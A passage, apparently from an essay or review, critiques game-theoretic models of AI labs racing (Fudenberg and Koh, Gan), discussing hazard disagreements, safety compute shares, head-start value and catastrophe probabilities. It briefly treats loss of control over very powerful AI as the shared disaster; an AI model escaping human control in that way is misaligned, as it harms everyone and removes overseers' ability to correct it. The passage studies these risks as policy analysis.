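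Real labs disagree about how dangerous AI is, unlike the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose that in the earlier example, one lab puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.3. The second lab expects to gain by breaking an agreement to pace, so the agreement fails even though the first lab wants to keep it. Shared tests of dangerous capabilities could help by narrowing such disagreements.

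The assumption that one disaster ruins every company fits a loss of control over very powerful AI, but smaller accidents do more harm to the lab responsible than to its rivals, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack. A lab therefore has more reason to be careful about such accidents than either model implies.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the companies do. Labs do much of the safety research themselves, and Amodei argues that researchers need capable models to learn how to control dangerous ones. A pause is less useful if it also slows safety research. Gan does link safety to the resources labs devote to it. The 5% of computing power that goes to safety in the main scenario is close to the 6% that Anthropic reported, although Anthropic's figure is a share of its research computing only.

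Gan's result also depends on how much a head start helps. In Gan's model, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level. The lead among real labs changed repeatedly between November 2025 and October 2026, so being a few months ahead may help less than Gan assumes. If a head start mattered half as much, racing labs would spend about 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.
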